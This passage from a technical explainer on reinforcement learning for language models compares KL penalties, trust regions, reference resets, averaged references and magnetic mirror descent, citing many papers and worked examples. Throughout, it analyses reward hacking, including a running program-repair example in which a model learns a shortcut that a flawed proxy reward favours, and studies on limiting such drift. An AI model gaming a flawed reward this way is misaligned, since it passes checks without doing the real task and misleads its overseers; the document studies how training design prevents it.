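Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens, R is 1, and an update shifts 5% of the probability at the first token and changes nothing else. The first bound subtracts about 5,000, which is useless because the average reward cannot change by more than 2. The second subtracts 0.2. If the update instead shifts 0.01% of the probability at every token, the first bound subtracts 0.02 and the second subtracts 0.4.

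Qi and colleagues also argue that clipping works poorly with large vocabularies. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, though 19% of the probability has moved. Their algorithm, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates the divergence between the two next-token distributions. It blocks an update when the divergence is over a threshold and the update would move the policy further away. Comparing the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. The estimated changes in the two examples are then 0.0099 and 0.19. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens worked about equally well.

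Their experiments also show that it matters which probabilities the trust region is measured from. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the gap between the probabilities grew. Training also collapsed when the trust region was measured from probabilities recomputed by the training software. DPPO, which measures from the probabilities used to generate the data, reached nearly 100% accuracy.

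The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, which penalized a response by lowering the probability of one of its tokens by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates was enough to stabilize training. Learning rates in this kind of training are already very low, so the finding from simulated robots that a low learning rate is enough does not apply to language models.

In larger runs, DPPO learned faster than clipping, and with a learned reward model it also reached a higher reward. One of the resulting models won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, so in that case the higher proxy reward came with better responses. But DPPO takes a new reference with each batch of data, so it doesn't limit how far the model moves in total.

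### Where exact updates lead

Suppose each update finds the policy π that maximizes

η · E[r(y)] − KL(π‖πₜ)

where πₜ is the current policy and η is the step size. Dividing by η gives the familiar objective with a penalty of β = 1/η and πₜ as the reference. Its optimum is already known:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(ηr(y)) / Zₜ

The same formula gives πₜ in terms of the policy before it, and so on back to the starting policy. Each update contributes another factor of exp(ηr(y)). The constants Zₜ are the same for every response, so they merge into a single constant Z. After k updates,

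π_k(y) = π₀(y) · exp(kηr(y)) / Z

A fixed penalty of strength β against the starting model gives the policy π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. When β = 1/(kη), this is identical to the policy reached after k updates of step size η, each penalized against the previous step. Limiting each update in this way therefore has the same result as a penalty against the starting model that weakens towards zero as the updates accumulate.

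Mathematicians call this procedure mirror descent. Schulman and colleagues noticed in 2015 that their theoretical algorithm resembled it, and Zhang describes a single update penalized against the sampler as one iteration of it. Ackermann and colleagues rely on the same equivalence for occasional reference resets. If every earlier round converged, the optimum in round i matches the optimum under a fixed penalty of β/i, though the two methods performed differently in practice. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a choice of goal, because training pursues reward minus a penalty when the reference is fixed but reward alone when it is renewed at each iteration.

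In the program-repair example, where the shortcut starts at 1%, each update with η = 2 multiplies the shortcut's odds by e² ≈ 7.39.

| Updates | Shortcut's share | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the start (nats) | Equivalent fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 | 0.125 |
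| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 | 0.1 |

With the stepwise reference, the shortcut's probability reaches 6.9%, the limit under a fixed penalty of β = 0.5, after the first update and then keeps rising. No update moves the policy by more than 0.42 nats, and all five add up to 0.98, yet the policy ends 4.56 nats from where it began. The last two updates are smaller than the two before them, so someone who watched only the size of the updates would think the run was settling down just as the shortcut took over.

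The policy after k updates depends on k and the step size η only through their product kη, so a smaller η means more updates are needed to get the same policy. At η = 0.2, the shortcut's probability reaches 6.9% after 10 updates and 99.6% after 50. For any η, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to the responses with the highest reward.

Being rare at first delays this only a little. With η = 2, a shortcut that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 55% at the seventh update. A correct proof that starts out equally rare becomes common just as fast, so the stepwise reference allows both.

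Refitting the reward model between updates changes the exponent to η times the sum of all the reward functions used so far. The result is the same as training on their average with a fixed penalty of 1/(kη). Errors that differ between reward models tend to cancel in the average, but an error they all share remains, and its influence grows with k.

Real updates are not exact, mainly because training sees a limited number of responses. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study repeated training on responses that were sampled once. Making a correct response common takes on the order of 1/p samples, where p is its starting probability, and extra passes over the data cannot help if the response was never sampled. Sampling again from the updated policy helps because each successful update makes the response more likely to appear. A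 shortcut with a probability of 1% would turn up within the first few hundred samples, but one with a probability of one in a million could go unsampled for a long time. Shu and colleagues also show that an update that stops short of its optimum adds an error to the exact mirror-descent step.

The equivalence is for whole responses, but many algorithms reweight each next token by its advantage. Zhang shows that the product of these token-level targets equals the whole-response formula only in a special case, so for such algorithms 1/(kη) is an approximate guide.

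### Adding up limited steps

Many training runs only keep each update below some limit, without solving for the best policy at each step. The question is then what a limit of δ nats per update implies after K updates. Total variation, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first policy and the last is at most the sum of the distances covered by the steps. By Pinsker's inequality, a step of δ nats has a total variation of at most √(δ/2). Therefore

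total variation from the start ≤ K · √(δ/2)

At δ = 0.01, each update adds at most 0.071 to the total variation distance. The bound is 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Since total variation can never exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out from the fifteenth update on. The TRPO runs on Atari games took 500 updates. Making δ a hundred times smaller delays the point where the bound becomes empty only tenfold, to 142 updates.

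The large drift this bound allows can happen. In the program-repair example, a policy that moves towards the shortcut by 0.01 nats at every update goes from taking it 1% of the time to 99% in about 20 updates. The steps' KL divergences sum to 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the starting policy.

For language models the problem is often worse, because developers commonly measure KL divergence per token, and the divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. A limit of 0.01 nats per token therefore allows 10 nats for a 1,000-token response in a single update, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give any information.

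How far small steps lead depends on their direction. Policies for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, are usually Gaussian, meaning that the actions follow a bell curve around a mean. If the standard deviation σ stays fixed and the mean moves by a distance d, then

KL = d² / (2σ²)

A step of 0.01 nats moves the mean by about 0.14σ. A hundred such steps in the same direction move it by about 14σ, and because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, it reaches 100 nats. If each step instead goes in an independent random direction, under the same step limit, the steps largely cancel and the average divergence after 100 steps is only 1 nat. After 500 steps, the divergence is 2,500 nats in the first case and averages 5 nats in the second.

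Sampling noise differs between batches, so its effect is closer to the random case, but a flaw in the reward pushes the policy the same way at every update. Step limits are therefore weakest against the drift that worries designers most, in which a persistent error slowly changes what the system favours.

### What restores a bound

One remedy is to fix the number of updates in advance. After k exact updates with rewards between 0 and R, the divergence from the starting policy is at most kηR nats, which is the R/β bound with β = 1/(kη). Five updates with η = 2 and a maximum reward of 1 therefore give a divergence of at most 10 nats. This works only if the count includes all later training. If developers start a new run from the finished model and count from zero, the new bound limits divergence from that model rather than from the original.

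Shrinking the steps can have the same effect, but only if they shrink fast enough. If η starts at 2 and halves after each update, the step sizes add up to less than 4, and the shortcut never passes 35.5%. If η instead follows the sequence 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit, and the shortcut still reaches 99.6% after 83 updates.

A cap on path length also works if length is measured suitably, for example by total variation. If the steps add up to at most 0.1, no response's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, and the average of a reward between 0 and R can change by at most 0.1R. Capping the sum of KL divergences does not work, because the same overall change gives a smaller sum when it is split into smaller steps. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 99% takes a total of about 0.2 nats in steps of 0.01 nats, but only about 0.02 nats in steps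 of 0.0001 nats, so a slow enough run could move any distance without exceeding the cap.

Under such a cap, a policy can use up its allowance on movement that cancels out, like the walker who paces back and forth. In the Gaussian example, 100 random steps cover a path about ten times as long as the typical distance between start and end. The cap also gives little protection against rare disasters, since a response that starts with a probability of one in a billion could still rise to 10%.

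The remaining option is to add a second penalty against the starting policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) combines both penalties in one update, whose reference is a weighted geometric mixture of the starting policy and the current one. Each update undoes a fixed fraction of the accumulated change in log-probabilities. If the reward is bounded, the policy stays within a finite distance of the starting policy, no matter how many updates follow.

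## Resetting the reference during training

Some developers keep a KL penalty but renew its reference every so often. They proceed as follows:

1. Copy the starting model and freeze the copy as the reference.
2. Train the policy for a few hundred steps or more with a KL penalty against this reference.
3. Overwrite the reference with the current policy. The divergence falls to zero, and so does the penalty.
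4. Return to step 2.

Step 3 resets the reference to the current model. The reference stays fixed within each round and changes only between rounds, so each round amounts to one large step. As with exact updates, k fully converged rounds at strength β give the same result as a single fixed penalty of strength β/k, so the limit on total change weakens with every round. A plot of the penalty doesn't show the total change, because the penalty returns to zero at each reset. To measure it, developers have to keep the original model and compare against it separately.

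### Why developers reset

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used resets to keep a long run going. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) because it steadied training and preserved variety in the model's answers. But as training went on, the penalty could dominate the loss, and the policy's updates shrank. They responded with a hard reset, which replaces the reference and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

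They reset the reference when scores on held-out tasks fell or stopped improving, not on a fixed schedule. The first reset came after the first of eight successive runs. When they extended that run without resetting, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After the reset, scores kept rising. This suggests that resetting the reference helps, but the reset also changed the optimizer. Some later runs also added new data, a changed reward, more sampled answers or longer contexts, so the final gains (14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding) reflect all of these changes together.

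The explanation is also a little puzzling because β is so small. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the divergence would have to reach 10,000 nats to cancel it. Part of the answer may be how the method estimates divergence. For each sampled token it computes w − ln w − 1, where w is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. This is usually tiny. But if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, the estimate is about 9,000, and the penalty on that token is about 0.9 even at β = 0.0001. Such tokens are rare, though sampling at a high temperature, as the Nvidia researchers did, makes them more common. In some runs, they saw the measured divergence spike just as progress stalled. Resetting the reference returns every w to 1, which brings the estimate back to zero.

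DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, which allows 25 resets before the end. Its reason, similar but not identical to Nvidia's, is that the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and renewing the reference balances exploration against stability. DeepSeek set β to 0.001. For a reward between 0 and 1, that makes the R/β bound 1,000 nats, so even a permanent reference would have done little to limit where training ended. In both companies' recipes, the penalty mainly keeps training stable.

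DeepSeek limited the drift differently when the reward came from a learned model. The last stage of R1's training took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards from preference models only in the final 400 because longer use led to reward hacking. Those 400 steps are the same length as one interval between resets.

### Resets in preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It also uses a reference. For each pair, let m be

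m = ln( π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) ) − ln( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) )

This margin is positive when the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. The pair's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(βm)). At the start, m is 0 and this weight is 0.5. With β = 0.05, a margin of 60 reduces the weight to about 0.05, so a pair that the policy has learned well hardly affects training. A reset returns the margin to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the same pair pushes the policy in the same direction again.

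In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update DPO's reference during training and call the method TR-DPO, after trust regions. They tried resetting the reference at fixed intervals and blending the policy's parameters into it at every step. They wanted to address a known fault of DPO: it often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, with the rejected one falling faster, and the lost probability goes to text that appears in no pair. They suspect that this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens out as the margins grow, and that a reset restores its curvature. In a toy problem, DPO did shift probability to sequences outside the data, and TR-DPO shifted it back to the preferred ones.

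Results on real tasks were good but uneven. GPT-4 compared summaries from models trained with resets every 512 steps to summaries from models trained without them. With 6.9 billion parameters, the model with resets won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%. With 12 billion parameters, it won 42.0% and lost 45.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, resets every 32 steps raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.2% to 27.7%, although the 18.2% for plain DPO came from another team's paper. For a version of Llama that already followed instructions well, the rate rose only from 40.3% to 42.8%.

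Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared quality at equal distances from the original model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the original, plain DPO and TR-DPO scored alike. Farther away, plain DPO got worse while TR-DPO kept improving and reached a higher peak. Lowering β let plain DPO move farther from the original, but its answers were not as good as TR-DPO's at that distance. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty had changed only how far the policy moved along a single curve of quality against distance, whereas TR-DPO also changed the quality at a given distance.

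Others have had less success. Ackermann and colleagues tested TR-DPO on summarization with four models. Resets lowered the win rate by 0.4 and 1.4 points for two models and raised it by 1.2 and 1.8 points for the other two. Other researchers have still adopted the idea. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes a method that trains image-reading models in stages, from easy to hard, and resets the reference after each stage so that a distant reference does not limit learning in the later ones.

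### How training can lose the best answer

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for resets. The argument centres on coverage, which for a single prompt is the average number of attempts a model needs to produce an optimal response, meaning one with the highest possible reward. This equals 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response, so a model that gives one 20% of the time has a coverage of 5. For many prompts, coverage is the average of these numbers, and lower is better.

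Training that raises the average reward can still make coverage worse. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the policy computes their probabilities from a separate score for each. Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which here is 0.865.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Change in score (relative) | Probability after an exact update, η = 1 |
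|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 20% | +0.027 | 22.2% |
| Second-best | 0.95 | 70% | +0.060 | 73.8% |
| Bad | 0 | 10% | −0.087 | 4.1% |

The second-best response gains more than twice as fast as the best one because it is more common. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, a small gradient step lowers the probability of the best response, even though it raises the average reward. An exact update, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηr), never lowers the probability of the best response, because it always favours the response with the higher reward.

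Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage can become extreme, which they call coverage collapse. For any target ε of at most 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and a starting model whose coverage is at most 6. Any run of gradient ascent that gets within ε of the highest reward, and stays there, must first pass through a policy whose coverage is about exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant. Making the target four times as precise doubles the exponent. The average reward rises during the collapse, so the collapse can't be detected from the reward curve as it happens. The reward then plateaus, because a response with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

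The theorem assumes exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. It holds for any learning rate up to 1/5 and for a KL penalty of any strength against the starting model. A strong penalty may prevent the collapse, but then the run never reaches its target.

The three responses above show why. Their two best rewards differ by only 0.05, so a fixed penalty needs a β of about 0.0085 to make the best response 99 times as likely as the second-best. With that β, a policy that always gives the second-best response incurs a penalty of only 0.0085 × ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.003, while its average reward has risen by 0.085. In general, β has to shrink in proportion to ε for the optimum to be good enough, which makes the penalty too weak to prevent the collapse.

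Resets allow a strong penalty because no single round has to reach the goal. At β = 1, the optimum of each round lies close to its reference, and training can reach it by a fairly direct path. The small gains add up over many rounds, so in the example, 117 exact rounds at β = 1 produce the same 99-to-1 ratio as one run at β = 0.0085.

### How fast resets converge

For exact rounds, the speed follows from the equivalence with a fixed penalty. After T rounds of step size η (that is, with β = 1/η in each), the policy is the best possible one under a fixed penalty of strength 1/(ηT). It must therefore score at least as well on that objective as a policy that gives only optimal responses, in the same proportions as the starting model. If the starting model gives an optimal response with probability p, this comparison policy earns the highest possible reward and has a divergence of ln(1/p). The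 trained policy's average reward can fall short by at most ln(1/p)/(ηT). Averaging over prompts gives

highest possible reward − average reward ≤ ln C / (ηT)

where C is the starting model's coverage. With C = 6 and η = 1, the shortfall after 100 rounds is at most 0.018.

In practice, each round ends only near its optimum, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round gets close enough, almost the same rate holds, with ln(2C) in place of ln C. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. But this condition is very strict. For C = 6 and 100 rounds, the policy has to end each round within about 0.00000005 nats of its target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may work well without meeting it. Huang and colleagues still advise developers to solve each round more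 thoroughly than the usual one to four gradient steps allow.

They also show that the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ for a simplified PPO with a KL penalty and resets, whereas gradient ascent with a fixed reference needs exponentially many on the problem they constructed. Similar guarantees hold for simplified versions of the methods behind the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. These methods measure each new policy against the latest one.

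These step counts apply to softmax linear policies, where each response has a fixed list of numerical features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features. These assumptions are reasonable for adjusting the last layer of a network but not for retraining the whole network. The theory also treats each response as a single choice, so it doesn't cover tasks in which a model acts many times in a row.

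Huang and colleagues also assume that training observes the true reward, and this assumption matters most for safety. Under it, a policy that moves towards the reward is succeeding, however far it ends up from where it started. If the reward is a proxy, the theorems still hold, but "optimal" means optimal according to the proxy. In the program-repair example, where the model starts by taking the shortcut 1% of the time, the shortcut is then the optimal response and the coverage is 100. With exact rounds at η = 2, the rate above guarantees that the model takes the shortcut at least 95% of the time after 47 rounds.

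With the same substitution, coverage collapse can be helpful. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit and the second-best is honest, plain gradient training may happen to make the exploit too unlikely to be sampled, while resets keep it likely enough to be found. Developers can't rely on this accident, whereas a fixed penalty is designed to limit the exploit.

### Resets with a flawed reward

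Ackermann and colleagues tested resets against a proxy reward and found that, on summarization, they mostly reduced reward hacking, even though resets would seem to make it worse.

Their design resembles that of Gao and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. They used this model to label 278,496 pairs of Reddit post summaries for training the proxies. They then trained language models with a version of GRPO, normally resetting the reference every 200 steps, and used the gold model to measure how often the resulting summaries beat human-written ones.

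| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, three models scored clearly higher and the fourth scored half a point lower. The smaller Pythia model with resets even outscored the larger one without them. The runs with resets used a much stronger penalty. For the smaller Pythia model, the search for the best β covered 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without.

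The β/k equivalence implies that resets weaken the penalty over time, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they help. Ackermann and colleagues used the smaller Pythia model to test whether a weaker penalty against the original model would work as well. They first lowered β for the whole run, and no value matched the resets. They then kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, to match the optima of the rounds with resets. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but still fell short of resets. The result also counts against the Nvidia explanation, at least for this task, because shrinking the penalty should have been enough if an overgrown penalty were the whole problem.

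Another comparison paired a run at β = 0.06 without resets with one at β = 0.3 with resets. The equivalence predicts that the two runs will give similar results after about five rounds. At 1,200 steps, their proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was markedly higher with resets.

This is why the summarization result is evidence against the view that resets always worsen reward hacking. If a reset only removed a restraint, the policy with resets should have been no better than the one without them at the same proxy score, but its gold score was higher. Staying closer to the original model doesn't fully explain this, since resets also gave higher gold scores at the same divergence from that model. The equivalence holds only for exact optima. Many different policies can have the same proxy score, and resets seem to lead training to better ones.

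Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flat optima. At a sharp peak of the proxy reward, a small change to the policy makes the score drop steeply. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak is probably an error in the proxy. Gradient training tends to move the policy into flatter regions, but mostly late in a round, after the reward has levelled off. In their measurements, the gradient grew suddenly after each reset and then shrank. As it shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the proxy's scores for the policy's own summaries matched the gold model's more closely. The next round then began where the proxy was more accurate, and a strong penalty kept the policy nearby. Lowering β while keeping the original reference does not pull the policy towards that region.

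Two further findings fit this account. Rounds of more than 200 steps generally gave better results, though they took more computation. If flatness is what helps, a method that directly optimizes for it should help more. One such method, a penalty on the size of the gradient with no reference policy, outperformed both resets and the fixed penalty for all three models on a second task.

The supporting proof is further from practice, because it assumes continuous actions that follow a bell curve, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A proxy can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, for instance if it slightly favours longer answers everywhere. Flatness does not protect against such an error, and each reset would let the policy move further in the same wrong direction. The experiments were also fairly short. The runs that compared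 different round lengths took 1,500 steps, which allows only seven resets at 200 steps per round, compared with 25 for R1-Zero. The gold score might still have fallen in a much longer run.

The second task was AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. Resets had no consistent advantage over a fixed reference. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference. The corresponding scores were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues used the win rate during training to decide when to stop these runs early, so the results would not show any later decline.

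The experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model was repeated three times, each time with a new starting policy and a new reward model. Resets lost to the fixed penalty in two repetitions (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and won in the third (42.4% against 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. Three repetitions are too few to establish that resets help mainly when the reward is reliable, but the results are consistent with that explanation.

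## Using a fixed and a moving reference together

A penalty against the starting policy determines where training ends up, while a penalty against the previous policy determines how fast it gets there. Designers who want both effects can subtract both penalties. Each update then finds the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ)

where π₀ is the starting policy and πₜ the current one.

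### One update with two penalties

The two penalties merge into one. Apart from a constant that does not depend on π, their sum equals (β + 1/η) · KL(π‖m), where the new reference m is a weighted geometric mixture of the two old ones:

m(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−w) · πₜ(y)^w, with w = 1/(1 + βη)

In other words, the log-probabilities of m are weighted averages of those of π₀ and πₜ. The best policy under a single penalty is already known, so the update is

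πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−w) · πₜ(y)^w · exp(ηw · r(y))

Training reaches a fixed point when an update leaves the policy unchanged. Setting πₜ₊₁ and πₜ both equal to π and solving gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The step size η cancels out, leaving the optimum under the fixed penalty alone.

In the program-repair example, β = 0.5 and η = 2 give w = ½, so each update closes half the remaining gap in log-odds.

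| Updates | Shortcut's share, both penalties | Shortcut's share, stepwise penalty only | Equivalent fixed β, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 35.5% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 80.3% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 96.8% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 99.6% | 0.52 |
| Limit | 6.9% | 100% | 0.5 |

A smaller η only slows the approach. At η = 0.2, the share is 6.8% after 50 updates. After t updates, the policy is the optimum under a fixed penalty of β/(1 − wᵗ). This penalty is always larger than β, so the R/β bound holds throughout.

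The resting point also does not depend on the policy's current position. If a run with only the stepwise penalty has already reached a share of 99.6%, adding the fixed penalty lowers it to 17% after three updates and 9% after five.

The bound also holds when the reward model changes. With both penalties, older rewards count for less and less instead of adding up without limit. At β = 0.5 and η = 2, the latest reward has weight 1, the one before it ½, then ¼ and so on, so the weights never sum to more than 1/β = 2. An error shared by every reward model can still do as much damage as the fixed penalty allows, but more rounds of refitting do not raise that limit.

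### Magnetic mirror descent and PPO

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, call this update magnetic mirror descent. The fixed reference is the magnet, which pulls the policy toward it, while the other penalty keeps each step short. They developed the method for two-player zero-sum games. Each player's rewards shift whenever the opponent changes policy, so jumping straight to the best reply can make both players cycle through policies without settling.

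They prove that the divergence between the solution and the current policies shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη per update, provided that η is at most β/L². Here L measures how much the rewards change when the players' policies change. In the program-repair example the rewards do not change, so L is zero and any η works. In a game whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, L is 1 and η can be at most β. With the largest allowed η, the guaranteed reduction per update is a fifth at β = 0.5 but only 1% at β = 0.1. A weak magnet therefore makes training slow. With no magnet, a closely related method, in which one player uses gradient descent and the other uses gradient ascent, cycles or diverges at any step size.

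Ordinary RLHF with PPO already uses both a fixed and a moving reference. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of GRPO explains that developers can combine PPO's clipping with a fixed penalty by subtracting β · ln(π/π₀) from the reward, while GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective. Clipping corresponds only loosely to a penalty against the previous step, because it does not pull the policy back. Still, if developers set β to zero, training may look just as steady, but nothing fixes where it will stop.

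For their larger games, Sokota and colleagues modified an existing PPO program to implement their method. They then trained a separate opponent to exploit each finished player. Their players became harder to exploit between 1 million and 10 million training steps, while ordinary PPO players did not reliably improve. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since they tuned β and η for their own method and left PPO at its default settings.

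### A reference that trails behind

Designers can also use one reference that moves slowly. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) penalize divergence from a running average of the policy's own weights, which they update at every step:

average ← (1 − μ) · average + μ · current weights

With μ = 0.01, the average moves 1% of the way toward the current model at each step. Ramé and colleagues value this because the penalty loosens automatically during training. Early on, the average is still close to the starting model, so the penalty keeps the policy near that model. Later, as the average moves away, the policy can move further and earn more reward.

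The averaged reference limits how far the policy can get from it, but not how far both can drift from the starting point. Suppose that, in the program-repair example, the reference averages log-probabilities instead of weights, and that the policy always reaches its optimum for the current reference. At β = 0.5, the shortcut's log-odds are always 2 higher under the policy than under the reference. The reference closes 1% of that gap per step, so both rise by 0.02 each time, and a hundred steps move the reference about as far as one hard reset. The shortcut's probability starts at 6.9%, passes 50% after 130 steps and reaches 99% after 360.

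The analysis in *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) leads to the same conclusion for real weights. Zhang and Ba study how far the policy gets ahead of the average when the reward keeps pushing in one direction, and their equations imply that this lead settles at a constant value while the weights keep moving. For example, if the penalty corrects 9% of the lead at each step and μ is 0.01, the lead settles at ten times the size of an unpenalized step, and the policy then moves at a tenth of its unpenalized speed. With a fixed reference, the same penalty would stop the policy about 11 unpenalized steps from the start.

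Averaged references still work well, at least on tasks with reliable rewards. Zhang and Ba raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. They also changed how GRPO estimates the KL divergence, so the averaged reference accounts for only part of these gains.

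### Returning towards the start

*WARP* has two further stages. Ramé and colleagues merge the weights of several separately trained policies, then move the merged model part of the way back towards the model that started the round. This last step reduces the round's change in weights by a proportion, such as half, so it sets no absolute limit on the size of the change.

Repeating the procedure lets displacement accumulate, because the halfway model becomes the starting point for the next round. If every round moves the weights by a distance D in the same direction and keeps half of that movement, ten rounds move them by 5D. If each round instead interpolated back towards the original model, displacement would never exceed D. Only the last interpolation in *WARP* is towards the original model. Ramé and colleagues report higher reward at the same KL divergence for the language model Gemma 7B,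 but each round requires several training runs.

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* resets the policy itself instead of changing the penalty. During training, the method keeps a running average of the policy's weights. From time to time, it replaces the policy with this average and then resets the average to the initial model. Each new average therefore includes the initial weights, which can bound the policy's total displacement from the initial model even though the objective has no term for it.

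The bound is tighter when more of the initial model remains in the average. Suppose training moves the weights by one unit per step in a constant direction, with μ = 0.01 and a reset every 100 steps. The initial weights then make up about 37% of each average. The policy's distance from the start just after a reset settles at 100 units, and it never exceeds 200 units before the next reset. With resets every 500 steps, less than 1% of the initial model remains, and the limit rises to about 61,000 units, which no ordinary run would reach. These are distances between weights, and a small change in weights can sometimes change behaviour a lot. In its experiments, Elastic Reset reached higher reward with less drift than the standard KL penalty.

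### Initial, averaged and current teachers

Self-distillation offers the most direct recent comparison of these references. One copy of a model, the student, answers a problem unaided, while another copy, the teacher, is also given extra information such as the correct solution. Training moves the student's next-token predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher can be the initial model, the current one or an average.

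This teacher supplies a goal as well as an anchor. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training is equivalent to maximizing an implicit reward, which is how much seeing an example solution raises a response's log-probability. A frozen teacher sets a fixed target. In the paper's tool-use test, the teacher that saw the examples was only 0.68 nats from the base model, versus 1.26 nats for a model trained to imitate the examples. A student that matched such a teacher exactly would end up no further from the base model than the teacher. When the teacher is the current model, the target moves away as the student approaches it. In the paper's experiments, a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, using the current model as teacher led to divergence, and a running average worked best.

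*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same order for coding problems. It also tests a trust-region teacher, which *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as a geometric interpolation between the initial and current teachers. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares update schedules on chemistry questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the current model, using competition mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

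| Source | Task | Initial teacher | Running average | Current teacher | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | Coding, best score within 90 steps | 48.8 | 49.3 | 36.1 | 50.6 (trust region) |
| Guo and colleagues | Chemistry, 100 steps | 69.7 | 71.3 | Stopped early | 75.5 (copied every 50 steps) |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 48.0 | – | 65.8 | – |
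| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 25.3 | – | 60.0 | – |

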